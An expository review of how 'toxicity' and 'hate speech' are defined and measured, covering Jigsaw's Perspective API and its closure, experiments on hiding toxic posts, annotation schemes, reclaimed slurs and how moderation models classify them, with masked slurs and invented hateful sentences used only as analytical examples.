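Jigsaw's wording varied over the years. Google's launch announcement used "or", but a definition for raters in a later competition described a rude comment "that is somewhat likely" to make people leave, which again required both conditions. Hartmann and colleagues compared documents rather than asking people to relabel comments under both rules, so it is unclear how many labels the difference changed. Some annotators may have ignored the wording and relied on their own sense of "toxic". Still, replacing "and" with "or" can only add comments to the toxic class, most obviously rude comments that bother nobody.

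### Do toxic comments make people leave?

Surveys give some evidence that abuse drives people away. Perspective's website cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27% of American internet users had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia survey in which 54% of people who had experienced harassment said they then took part less in the project where it happened. But both surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and both concern harassment, which is usually worse than a rude comment.

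Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested the effect of toxic text directly. In 2022 they recruited 742 social media users, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at adults in the United States. Participants installed a browser extension whose description did not mention toxicity. The extension only recorded their activity for the first two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid from 391 of them any post, comment or reply that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, while the other 351 saw everything. It hid about 7% of the first group's content, usually within half a second, and reduced the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

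If toxic comments made people leave, participants with cleaner feeds should have stayed longer. On the whole, they used the platforms less:

| Change per day from hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of active use | −1.3 | −0.4 (not significant) | −0.6 |
| Visits | −0.5 (not significant) | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Comment sections opened | −0.6 | −0.6 | Not measured |
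| Advertisements offered | −2.3 | −0.6 (weak evidence) | Not measured |
| Reactions and posts | −0.5 (weak evidence) | +0.5 (not significant) | +0.2 (weak evidence) |

Time on Facebook fell by about 9%. Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, and nearly all of that increase was on social media. Much of the lost time therefore seems to have moved to sites that still had toxic comments. The effects are modest, and the evidence for a fall in overall engagement was weaker when statistical uncertainty was calculated a different way.

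A second experiment suggests why toxic text can hold attention. The team asked 4,120 American adults to transcribe posts and let them open the comments underneath. Some participants saw a post declaring hatred of Black people, while others saw the same sentence about Mondays. The hateful version made people 9.4 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Some participants were later asked whether they had seen a toxic post, defined partly as one likely to make you leave. Among those who had seen the hateful version, 94% said they had. They apparently recognised the post as toxic and wanted to see what came next.

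These results are good evidence against the idea that toxic text generally makes readers use a platform less, but weaker evidence against the claim that it makes someone leave a discussion. A person can leave one discussion and keep using the platform. A vicious comment might also raise engagement by attracting several curious readers while driving out the person it attacks, and it would still fit the definition of toxicity. The study could not include anyone whom abuse had already driven off social media.

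The experiment's 0.3 threshold was meant to capture text that at least three in ten raters would call toxic, so most people would probably have considered some of the hidden posts harmless. Detoxify's developers also acknowledge that swearing can raise its scores too much. The experiment tested the effect of hiding posts that a classifier flagged, which may differ from the effect of hiding posts that readers find intolerable.

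People can engage more with a post without enjoying it. In the transcription experiment, participants rated the hateful post as less entertaining than the version about Mondays (24 versus 35 out of 100). A profane insult was slightly more entertaining than a polite rebuke (39 versus 34). People also wanted about $0.62 more to transcribe further posts after seeing the hateful one, but this result did not hold up when the team excluded participants from a pilot study.

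A later experiment suggests that the effects on readers are more complicated still. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, hid posts that scored above 0.33 on Perspective and followed 664 people for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and participants became lonelier. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The increase was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, perhaps because hiding toxic posts also hid what people they knew were arguing about. The study, which Jigsaw helped fund, did not measure whether people stayed on the platforms.

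Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw treated toxicity as a property of the text, when it is a reaction that differs between readers. This criticism seems right for a service that gives each comment the same score regardless of who reads it. It is a weaker objection to the concept of toxicity, since a forum could define toxicity by its effect on its own members, though the forum would then have to find out what makes them leave.

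### What a score of 0.8 means

Hartmann and colleagues deny that Perspective's toxicity scores correspond to annotator agreement. Perspective's documentation, as a user quoted it on GitHub, gave the example that "You are an idiot" might score 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would consider it toxic. That reading would be natural if the score predicted the share of annotators who chose the toxic label, but Jigsaw scaled the scores to a set of comments, half of which were toxic.

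The even split matters because most discussions contain far less toxic text. Suppose 0.8 is the correct probability that a comment in the balanced set is toxic, which means odds of 4 to 1. The starting odds in that set are 1 to 1, so the comment's text has multiplied them by four. In a forum where 1% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying by four gives 4 to 99, a probability of 4/103, or about 4%. If 10% of comments are toxic, the same calculation gives 4/13, or about 31%. This assumes that the forum's toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, which may not be true.

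A higher Perspective score means that the classifier is more confident that a comment is toxic, not that the comment is more harmful. In the transcription experiment, the post declaring hatred of Black people scored 0.80, while "You are a f\*\*\*ing moron" scored 0.98.

An average toxicity score does not show how common toxic comments are. A forum where every comment scores 0.2 has the same average as one where a fifth score 1 and the rest score 0. To estimate frequency, Wulczyn and colleagues compared their classifier with human labels and chose a threshold at which the number of false positives equalled the number of missed attacks. Precision and recall were both 0.63, so for every 100 real attacks, the classifier flagged 100 comments. The total was right, although 37 of those flags were wrong and 37 attacks were missed. A threshold chosen on one collection of comments may not balance the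 errors on another.

Scores are also hard to compare across languages and text lengths. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and its English equivalent scored 0.97. They also report that Perspective processed only the first 501 characters, so it could miss abuse at the end of a long comment.

Moderators can still use the scores to decide what to read first, such as comments above 0.9, without needing to know exactly how many people would dislike them. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's research group, advised against using the service to moderate automatically because it made too many errors.

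### The case for toxicity

For someone running a forum, a rule against toxicity has a practical advantage over a rule against hate speech because it needs no list of protected groups. A newspaper hosting a discussion of an election may want to remove a comment that calls a party's voters rats, whether or not political affiliation is on such a list. It may also want to remove personal abuse between two readers from the same group. Under a toxicity rule, moderators don't have to decide whether men are a dominant group or whether a word stands in for an ethnicity.

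The concept of toxicity also suits a host's purpose, since a newspaper can decline to publish a comment simply because it spoils the conversation. The models Jigsaw built from 16 million moderated New York Times comments went further in serving that purpose. Rieder and Skop list attributes for incoherent, insubstantial and spam comments, and for comments that the paper's moderators would probably reject.

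Critics can argue that civility depends on the forum. Swearing that football fans would ignore could upset people in a bereavement group, but Perspective scores the text without accounting for where it was posted. Hosts can partly correct for this by setting their own threshold or using the profanity and insult scores separately. They still have to decide how to handle a polite comment that tells a minority to leave, which a rule based only on manners would allow.

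The case is weaker outside forums. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that developers had started using Perspective to test language models and to filter their training text. A web page in a training collection is not a discussion that someone could leave. Hartmann and colleagues also point out that if developers use Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the finished model, the test will not reveal the filter's mistakes. Researchers have also used toxicity scores to study hate speech, although the definition was not written for that purpose.

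### The closure and what replaces it

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and is not helping users move to another service.

Once the Perspective service closes, nobody will be able to rescore a comment to check an earlier result. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines so that researchers could study how the scores were produced.

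Some of the alternatives keep at least part of Jigsaw's concept. Detoxify was trained on the competition data, so it carries over much of the original approach. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* defines toxic content for its moderation service as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", omitting the part about people leaving a discussion. A separate "derogatory" category covers harmful comments about people's identity or protected attributes.

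OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free service that sorts text into thirteen categories, has no general toxicity score but separates hate from harassment. Hate covers content that promotes hatred on grounds such as race, religion or disability, while harassment can have any target. OpenAI gives the example of hateful content about chess players, which counts as harassment because they are not a protected group. A comment calling a party's voters rats would probably be harassment too, but the same comment about Catholics would be hate. A complaint about a train would fit neither category.

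This division makes the results easier to interpret than a single toxicity score, but OpenAI has to decide which groups to protect, a choice Jigsaw's definition avoided. OpenAI also warns users not to read the scores as probabilities, in documentation quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*.

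## Where hate speech and toxicity overlap and where they part

OpenAI separates hate from harassment by the ground of the attack. Hate speech and toxicity also differ in their targets, their manner and their effects:

| | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A group, or a person as a member of one | Anyone, or nobody |
| Ground | A characteristic that the group shares, or seems to share | Any ground, or none |
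| Manner | Any, including polite | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable |
| Effect | Varies by definition: incitement, discrimination, or none required | Someone is likely to leave the discussion |

Hate speech is the narrower concept in terms of who is targeted and why, but toxicity is narrower in terms of manner, because hate speech can be polite. Neither is therefore just a stricter version of the other. Their effects are hard to compare because they fall on different people. Hate speech can lead to discrimination and violence, which harm the targeted group, including members who never saw the post, while toxicity affects whoever is in the discussion.

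Intent is another possible difference. Only some definitions of hate speech require it, and Perspective's definition of toxicity does not mention it. In psychology, a word like "aggression" implies a wish to harm. *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared 219 computer science papers with definitions from psychology and found that the papers often used the wrong term for the kind of language they studied.

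### Hateful or not, profane or not

Profanity is the easiest aspect of manner to check. Combining it with hatefulness gives four kinds of post, illustrated here with invented examples:

| | Not profane | Profane |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | "The 8:15 was late again." | "Forty minutes on this platform and still no f\*\*\*ing train." |
| Hateful | "I wish Catholics well, but they don't belong in this country and it is time for them to leave." | "Catholics should get the f\*\*\* out of this country." |

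Rossini, in *Beyond Incivility*, proposes separating tone from substance. A comment is uncivil because of some feature, such as a vulgar word or name-calling, that the writer could remove without changing the substance. A profane complaint about a train would be civil without its swear word, but removing the profanity from a post telling Catholics to leave would not remove the demand that they leave.

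Rossini had coders judge tone and substance separately in 12,330 comments on Brazilian political news from 2015. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, did the same for 2,030 memes, meaning captioned images, from a collection built to test hate speech classifiers. Both studies call the hostile substance "intolerance", which includes hate speech but also covers such things as attacks on political opponents' rights. The Brazilian shares below follow from the percentages that Rossini reports:

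| | Civil and tolerant | Uncivil but tolerant | Civil but intolerant | Uncivil and intolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian comments (Rossini) | 58% | 34% | 4% | 4% |
| Memes (Herrmann and colleagues) | 50% | 13% | 6% | 31% |

Among the intolerant Brazilian comments, 48% were civil, compared with about 16% of the intolerant memes. The comments are a better guide to ordinary discussion because the meme collection's creators chose its contents to challenge classifiers. The share of intolerant comments without profanity may be even higher than 48%, because Rossini's coders also counted personal attacks and accusations of lying as uncivil. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were intolerant, so treating incivility as a sign of intolerance would be wrong about nine times out of ten.

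The collection's creators had already labeled each meme as hateful or not. Their label matched the new intolerance label for 89% of the memes and the incivility label for 80%, so it mostly reflected what the memes expressed rather than their tone, although intolerance and incivility often coincided. However, only 35% of the politically intolerant memes were labeled hateful, compared with 92% of the racist ones. This fits the original definition of "hateful", which does not list political affiliation among its grounds.

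### Is all hate speech offensive?

Many researchers treat hate speech as one kind of offensive or toxic language. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025), in *Something Just Like TRuST*, define toxicity as consisting of hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, which makes all hate speech toxic by definition. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, hold that offensive language need not be hate speech, but that all hate speech is offensive. Their reasoning amounts to this:

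1. Offensive language is any communication that expresses malevolence towards a person or group.
2. Hate speech is any communication that expresses malevolence towards a person or group because of characteristics that the group's members share, or are thought to share.
3. Therefore, all hate speech is offensive language.

The conclusion follows because a text that meets the longer set of conditions must also meet the shorter one. Extending it to toxicity would also require assuming that all such malevolence meets both parts of Perspective's definition.

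#### One added element

The two definitions come from a taxonomy that Melis and colleagues built by comparing 20 existing definitions of hate speech. Most came from research papers, and the rest from platforms, official documents and two chatbots. The team identified 14 recurring elements and arranged them in three layers.

Four elements form the foundation. The form of communication is the text, image or speech that carries the message. The target is the person or group the message concerns. The problematic content is what the message expresses against them, such as a slur or a statement of loathing. The addressed attribute is the characteristic that motivates the attack. Another four elements add detail to these, for example by listing attributes such as race and religion. The remaining six add other information, including possible consequences, exceptions, and a statement that hate speech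 can be implicit.

Language is offensive when it combines the form, target and problematic content, and it becomes hate speech when the attribute is added. For example, calling a named politician the stupidest in the country is offensive, but it would be hate speech to say the politician is stupid because "those people" all are.

Melis and colleagues deliberately left protected groups out of the foundation of their taxonomy. A definition that relied on them would also depend on how protected groups are defined, which varies with law and culture. Leaving them out makes the taxonomy easier to reuse, but the basic definition then depends heavily on the phrase "inherent characteristics". An annotator would have to decide whether chess players or a party's voters have such characteristics.

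The taxonomy is also inconsistent about offence. Its formula for offensive language includes a target, yet Melis and colleagues accept that a text without one can be offensive, and give the example of someone swearing about how disgusting cauliflowers are. "Offensive" can therefore mean either hostile to someone or coarsely worded, and the argument that all hate speech is offensive works only with the first meaning.

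#### Courteous hatred

An essay written in the style of a scientific article could argue, in a regretful tone, that Catholics inherit a weaker capacity for reason and should be barred from public office. It could contain no insults or swear words and thank critics in advance for their comments. Broad definitions of hate speech, such as the Council of Europe's, would still cover it because it denigrates a religious group and justifies discrimination. Whether it is also offensive depends on how "offensive" is defined.

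If offence depends on wording, the essay shows that not all hate speech is offensive. It has no rude features to remove, so it counts as civil under Rossini's test. The civil but intolerant comments from Brazil suggest that such cases are not rare.

If offence is a matter of content, as in the taxonomy, the essay is offensive. Melis and colleagues' more detailed definition lists statements of inferiority and calls for exclusion as problematic content. But it also refers to "malevolent intentions", and the essay's author might object that it was written sincerely and without ill will toward Catholics. Replacing those words with "derogatory content" would solve that problem. The claim would then be true, but only because the definition of offence already included politely worded derogation, so it would give no reason to expect offensive wording in hate speech.

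The third possibility is to define offence by its effect, as Perspective partly does. The same essay could then be toxic on a newspaper's website, where it could well drive Catholic readers out of the discussion, but not on a forum where everyone agrees with it and perhaps nobody would leave. Counting any possible reader as the "someone" who might leave would avoid this inconsistency, but nearly every strong opinion would drive somebody away, so the effect would no longer distinguish toxic comments from others. Only the requirement that a comment be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable could still do so, and a courteous essay is disrespectful only in its content.

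It is unclear how often hateful posts go unchallenged. Rossini concludes that intolerance mostly appears in like-minded discussions, but in her statistical model, disagreement predicted incivility and had no significant relationship with intolerance.

*Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance* (Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that addresses the effect on readers more directly. The design calls for 2,000 participants each in Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, who see mock social media posts that attack women or LGBT people in either a civil or an uncivil tone. The team predicted that people would judge the uncivil posts more harshly and be more inclined to withdraw from political discussion after seeing them. They also expected members of the targeted groups to be more affected than others, whatever the tone. The paper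 reports no results. If the prediction about group members is right, a measure of toxicity based on average readers would underestimate how much politely worded attacks affect the people they target.

The claim that all hate speech is offensive therefore holds only if "offensive" includes politely worded derogatory content. Looking for hate speech only among rude posts, or only among posts that a toxicity classifier has flagged, can miss the polite kind.

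#### Definitions as prompts

If one element separates hate speech from offensive language, adding it to a prompt might help a language model tell them apart. Melis and colleagues tested a range of definitions on three small open models (Llama 3, Mistral and Flan-T5). Each model labelled 3,901 texts from each of the HateCheck, Dynamic and MHS collections as hate speech or not.

One of the prompts described hate speech as content conveying malevolent intentions towards a group or individual, which is the taxonomy's definition of offensive language. Another added that the group's inherent characteristics motivate the attack. The extra clause changed macro-F1 as follows, in percentage points:

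| | HateCheck | Dynamic | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Mistral | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Flan-T5 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −0.3 |

The clause raised Llama 3's scores and lowered Mistral's on every collection, though most changes were small. On HateCheck, Llama 3 scored highest, at 84.8, with no definition, perhaps because its training data included those texts. Flan-T5 scored better with any of the definitions than without one. These models are old, but Paschalides and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they gave written definitions to newer systems.

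Macro-F1 covers every kind of text, so it doesn't show how well a model handles offensive posts that aren't hateful. An analysis of Mistral's errors on HateCheck gives a closer measure. Without a definition of hate speech, the model misclassified 34.8% of the non-hateful texts that are easy to mistake for hate speech. A definition stating that attacks on someone's personality or opinions can be offensive without being hate speech reduced this to 23.3%, but Mistral then made more mistakes on disguised or indirect hate. The added distinction seems to have made it less likely to label any text hateful.

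### Directed or general, explicit or implicit

A courteous essay that names Catholics is easier to recognise as hateful than a joke that never mentions its target. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) helps describe such differences by sorting abusive language according to whether it is directed at a specific person or entity or at a general group, and whether it is explicit or implicit.

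Calling another user "a sad little f\*\*\*" is directed and explicit. Telling a beauty pageant contestant who has given a poor answer that her intelligence is "breathtaking" is directed but implicit, because the words are complimentary. Using a racial slur for a whole population is general and explicit. Saying that "most of them come north" and are good only at mowing lawns is general and implicit, because the reader has to work out who "they" are.

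Implicit abuse can be openly hostile. In one of Waseem and colleagues' examples, the writer complains about a "haven for terrorists" and wants to "send them all back home", but never names the ethnic group. The polite post about Catholics names the group and states its demand. A human reader needs background knowledge only for the post about terrorists.

Neither of the typology's questions concerns what the attack is based on. The "sad little f\*\*\*" insult therefore falls into the same category as a tweet that directs ethnic slurs at one user, although only the slurs are hate speech. To separate hate speech from other abuse, a researcher must also ask whether the attack is based on a group characteristic.

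The typology may help more with planning annotation. Waseem and colleagues expect people to agree more easily about directed abuse because they can identify a victim. They cite a cyberbullying study in which annotators agreed 93% of the time, and kappa values of about 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, whereas the 93% appears to be simple agreement, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

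### Contradictory vocabularies

Researchers also disagree about how the broader terms relate to one another. In *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023) collected definitions from 23 papers in computer science and the social sciences. They tabulated whether each paper treated one term as a synonym of another, a subcategory of it, or at least partly separate from it.

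The table contains several contradictions. One 2020 paper treats toxic language as a form of offensive language, while a 2021 paper does the reverse. Both can be right only if the two terms mean the same thing. The 2021 paper also treats uncivil language as a form of toxic language, but Rossini's work implies that some uncivil comments are not toxic. These claims contradict each other unless the two papers use the terms differently.

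Some of the disagreement may be accidental, because Pachinger and colleagues took certain relations from passing remarks. For example, they recorded abuse as a subcategory of toxicity based on a remark in one paper that clearly abusive words "can be directly classified as toxic". The paper's authors may not have meant this as a general rule. Still, anyone combining datasets has to check what the annotators meant by each label. A text labelled "offensive" in one collection might be labelled "toxic" or "abusive" in another, or not labelled at all.

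### Exclusive, nested and independent labels

The relationship between hate speech and offence also affects the form that annotators fill in. With mutually exclusive classes, they choose one label for each post. With nested classes, they first decide whether it is offensive, and consider hate speech only if it is. With independent labels, they answer both questions about every post. The table shows how annotators who judge offence by wording would label the four example posts:

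| Post | Exclusive | Nested | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8:15 was late again | Neither | Not offensive | Not offensive, not hateful |
| No f\*\*\*ing train | Offensive | Offensive, not hateful | Offensive, not hateful |
| Catholics should get the f\*\*\* out | Hateful or offensive, but not both | Offensive and hateful | Offensive and hateful |
| Wishing Catholics well but telling them to leave | Hateful | Not offensive | Not offensive, hateful |

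#### Mutually exclusive classes

The 2017 tweet collection by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues uses three mutually exclusive classes: hate speech, offensive language and neither. An annotator who finds a post both profane and hateful can record only one of these judgments. Two annotators who agree completely about what is wrong with the post may therefore choose different labels and appear to disagree about whether it is hateful.

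A rule that hate speech takes priority would fix this, but the offensive class would then contain only posts that are offensive and not hateful, so its size would no longer measure how much offensive language there was. The hate speech class would contain both polite and profane posts, with no record of which were which. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) considered the exclusive categories too restrictive and difficult to use, so in *Annotation Sensitivity* they relabelled 3,000 of the tweets and let annotators choose both.

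Mutually exclusive classes suit a moderator who has to choose a single response, such as deleting hate speech but only hiding other insults. The meme collection uses just two classes, hateful and not hateful. Herrmann and colleagues report that its creators considered the line between hateful and offensive content "murky" and less useful for deciding what to do.

#### Nested classes

*OLID*, a collection of 14,000 tweets described by Atil and colleagues, has three levels of labels. Annotators decide whether a tweet is offensive, then whether the offence has a target, and finally whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) describes a simpler scheme for comments on news articles. Annotators first look for pejorative terms or expressions. They consider whether the comment targets a group only if it contains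 such language.

Nested classes work well for the profane post about Catholics, since they record that it is both offensive and hateful. They also save time, because annotators can skip the later questions for most harmless posts. But they build in the assumption that all hate speech is offensive. If annotators judge offence by wording, they will mark the polite post as not offensive and never reach the question about hate.

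Rossini's figures give a rough idea of the possible loss. If her coders had looked for intolerance only in uncivil comments, they would have missed 48% of the intolerant ones, so recall could not have exceeded 0.52. For the memes, the limit on recall would have been about 0.84. Instructing annotators to count derogatory content as offensive, even when it is politely worded, would reduce the problem if they followed the instruction.

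#### Independent labels

Only independent labels keep all four kinds of post separate. In *It's Not Just Hate*, Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022) applied six labels to 40,136 British and American tweets about immigration. Profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination count as incivility, while discrimination and hostility count as intolerance. A tweet can have any combination of labels or none, so a profane attack on migrants can be marked as both uncivil and intolerant.

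More detailed labels require more examples. Bianchi and colleagues originally had separate labels for hateful speech, dehumanisation, serious personal threats or harassment, and threats to democracy, but found too few tweets of each kind to train a classifier. They merged these labels into "hostility", so hate speech cannot be counted from that label alone. They also selected about 60% of the sample by using Perspective to find potentially toxic tweets. Polite intolerance is therefore probably underrepresented, even though the labels could record it.

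Separate questions can also influence each other. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to five layouts of the same task. Annotators labelled 26.8% of the tweets as hate speech when both categories appeared on one screen, and 33.5% when they judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language.

Such choices also affect how language models label text. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 3,000 tweets and asked about hate speech and offensive language either together or separately. They also varied whether each prompt contained one tweet or six, and whether it asked the model to state its confidence. Across all combinations of model and task design, the share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The choice of model accounted for much of this range, but question order also mattered.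 Asking about both categories in one prompt, with offensive language first, raised the hate speech share by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

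## How context changes whether words are hateful

A post on its own often lacks what a reader needs to judge it. Suppose a woman mentions online that she is Catholic, and a stranger replies, "We don't want your kind here." The reply shuts her out because of her religion, so it is hate speech under any definition that covers calls for exclusion. The table changes one detail of this exchange at a time:

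| What changes | New situation | What the sentence does |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Her brother, also Catholic, sends it when she joins the family chat | Teases her |
| Target | She has said that she is a landlord, not that she is Catholic | Shuts her out, but not for a protected characteristic |
| Preceding message | She has asked what a sign outside an old boarding house said | Reports someone else's words |
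| Community | They are on a football forum whose members greet every newcomer this way | Welcomes her, if she knows the joke |

With a different target, the reply is still hostile and probably toxic, but most policies would not treat it as hate speech. In the other three cases the hostility disappears, although the football forum is less certain because a Catholic newcomer who doesn't know the custom may take the greeting as an attack and leave. A classifier that receives only the sentence gives it the same score in all of these cases.

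### Using a slur and mentioning it

The boarding house example depends on the use-mention distinction from the philosophy of language. Someone who says that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while someone who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give the bananas example in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* and trace the discussion back to Alfred Tarski and W. V. Quine. Under the definition they adopt, a speaker mentions a word when the sentence refers to a property of the word itself. In online arguments, that property is usually who said the word or whether anyone should say it.

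Using a slur is different from mentioning it. A man who shouts an anti-gay slur at his neighbour uses it, while the neighbour mentions it when he tells the police what the man shouted. The distinction also applies to whole claims. "Catholics are disloyal" makes an accusation, but "The idea that Catholics are disloyal is centuries old" only describes one. Quotation marks are an unreliable sign of a mention because people often leave them out in informal writing.

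Mentioning a slur can still hurt. The philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued in 2013 that slurs are prohibited words and that saying one can offend simply because it breaks the prohibition. Their view helps explain why newspapers mask slurs even in reports that condemn them. A writer can also pretend to quote an attack to spread it, and Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that mentions can hide a speaker's real intention. The use-mention distinction therefore helps more in identifying hate speech, which depends on whether the writer is attacking anyone, than toxicity, which depends partly on how readers react.

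### Reclaimed slurs

A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it once targeted use it among themselves without hostility. They are using the word rather than quoting or discussing it, so the distinction between use and mention does not separate their posts from hateful ones.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, follow the philosopher Robin Jeshion in distinguishing two ways a group can reclaim a slur. In pride reclamation, the slur becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, it expresses camaraderie within the group but is still unacceptable as a name for it, as with the n-word. Jeshion holds that a reclaimed word has gained a second meaning. The philosopher Claudia Bianchi proposed in 2014 that speakers instead echo the hostile use while making clear that they reject it. Her account more easily explains why outsiders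 can't just choose the friendly meaning, since nothing about them makes the rejection clear. On both accounts, a moderator may need to know who wrote a post to understand it.

#### Drag queens and white nationalists

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective. It rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Linguists had described "mock impoliteness", the exchange of friendly insults, as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility, but Perspective scored these insults as if they were sincere.

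Part of this result follows from the definition of toxicity, since a white nationalist who writes politely may deserve a low score for rudeness. The comparison therefore mainly shows that toxicity scores are a poor way to find hate speech. But the drag queens' scores were probably too high even as measures of toxicity, because an insult between friends is unlikely to make either of them leave the discussion.

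#### What community members think

Chance and colleagues collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur (the f-word). They recruited 21 annotators through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, and six to nine of them judged the posts for each slur. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first supposing its author belonged to the targeted group and then supposing the author did not.

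The team compared the share of annotators who would report a post with Perspective's identity attack score. The table gives the average difference between the two:

| Slur | If the author belongs to the group | If the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| F-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| B-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were much closer to people's judgments when the writer was an outsider than when the writer was Black. None of the 100 posts scored below 0.40. The post "this n\*\*\*a DOUBLED DOWN????" scored 0.73 higher than the share of annotators who would report it if a Black person had written it. The individual differences are only rough because Perspective's scores do not represent shares of people, but that problem affects both comparisons and cannot easily explain the large gap between them.

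Perspective also made errors unrelated to the author's identity, such as giving a high score to "Smoking 20 f\*\*s at once is insanity", in which the word is British slang for cigarettes.

The annotators also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, never exceeded 0.33 on any question. On the question of what kind of reclamation was present, if any, it was 0.18 for the b-word, 0.07 for the f-word and 0.05 for the n-word. Two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one recognised a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. In an interview, a trans participant said they did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men.

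Chance and colleagues conclude that this disagreement reflects real differences in how communities understand slurs, and that annotators from the right group cannot by themselves provide a single correct label. The interviews support this, but some disagreement probably came from the task. Annotators received no training and saw only the text, and some posts used the words in unrelated senses, including one about a dog.

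#### Testing Perspective's successors

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Christina Chance and Kai-Wei Chang used the same 300 posts to test Perspective and eight systems that might replace it. Four of the eight were general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat), and four were built for moderation (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard). For each post, Chance and Chang compared each system's answer, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the majority view of the community annotators.

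Agreement was poor. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs combined. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system scored below zero except Llama 3, which scored 0.04. The purpose-built systems were not consistently better or worse than the general models.

About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation were more accurate, and only with a prompt containing extra definitions. The program's F1 for reclaimed language would be 0.74, because it would find every reclaimed post with a precision of 0.59. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, so its F1 for reclaimed language was 0.

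The longer prompt defined reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion. F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma, whose F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, instead received a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average probability of a violation that it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more lenient towards both, but the larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it also separated them slightly better.

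The definitions had a more obvious effect on the models' explanations. Without them, explanations for reclaimed uses of the b-word included words like "affectionately" and "playful". With them, the explanations for all three slurs converged on "identity", "camaraderie" and "pride". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how models justified decisions more than how they made them. The two changes can't be compared on a common scale, and some of the gains in F1 were substantial, but the results are good evidence that a model can repeat a definition without applying it correctly.

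The longer prompt also told models to assume that the author belonged to the group, which was the assumption behind the human labels, while the shorter prompt did not. Some of the low agreement may therefore have arisen because the models weren't given the annotators' assumption, and some of the improvement may have come from adding it rather than from the definitions. This matters most for the n-word, because people's judgments of it depended heavily on who the author was.

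#### Language reclaimed in Black communities

Chance and Chang point out that the systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. The n-word was also the only slur for which the models did not name the affected community in their explanations until the prompt mentioned group membership. If platforms use these systems to remove posts, Black users are likely to lose more harmless posts than other users, and biased labels for African American English could make this worse.

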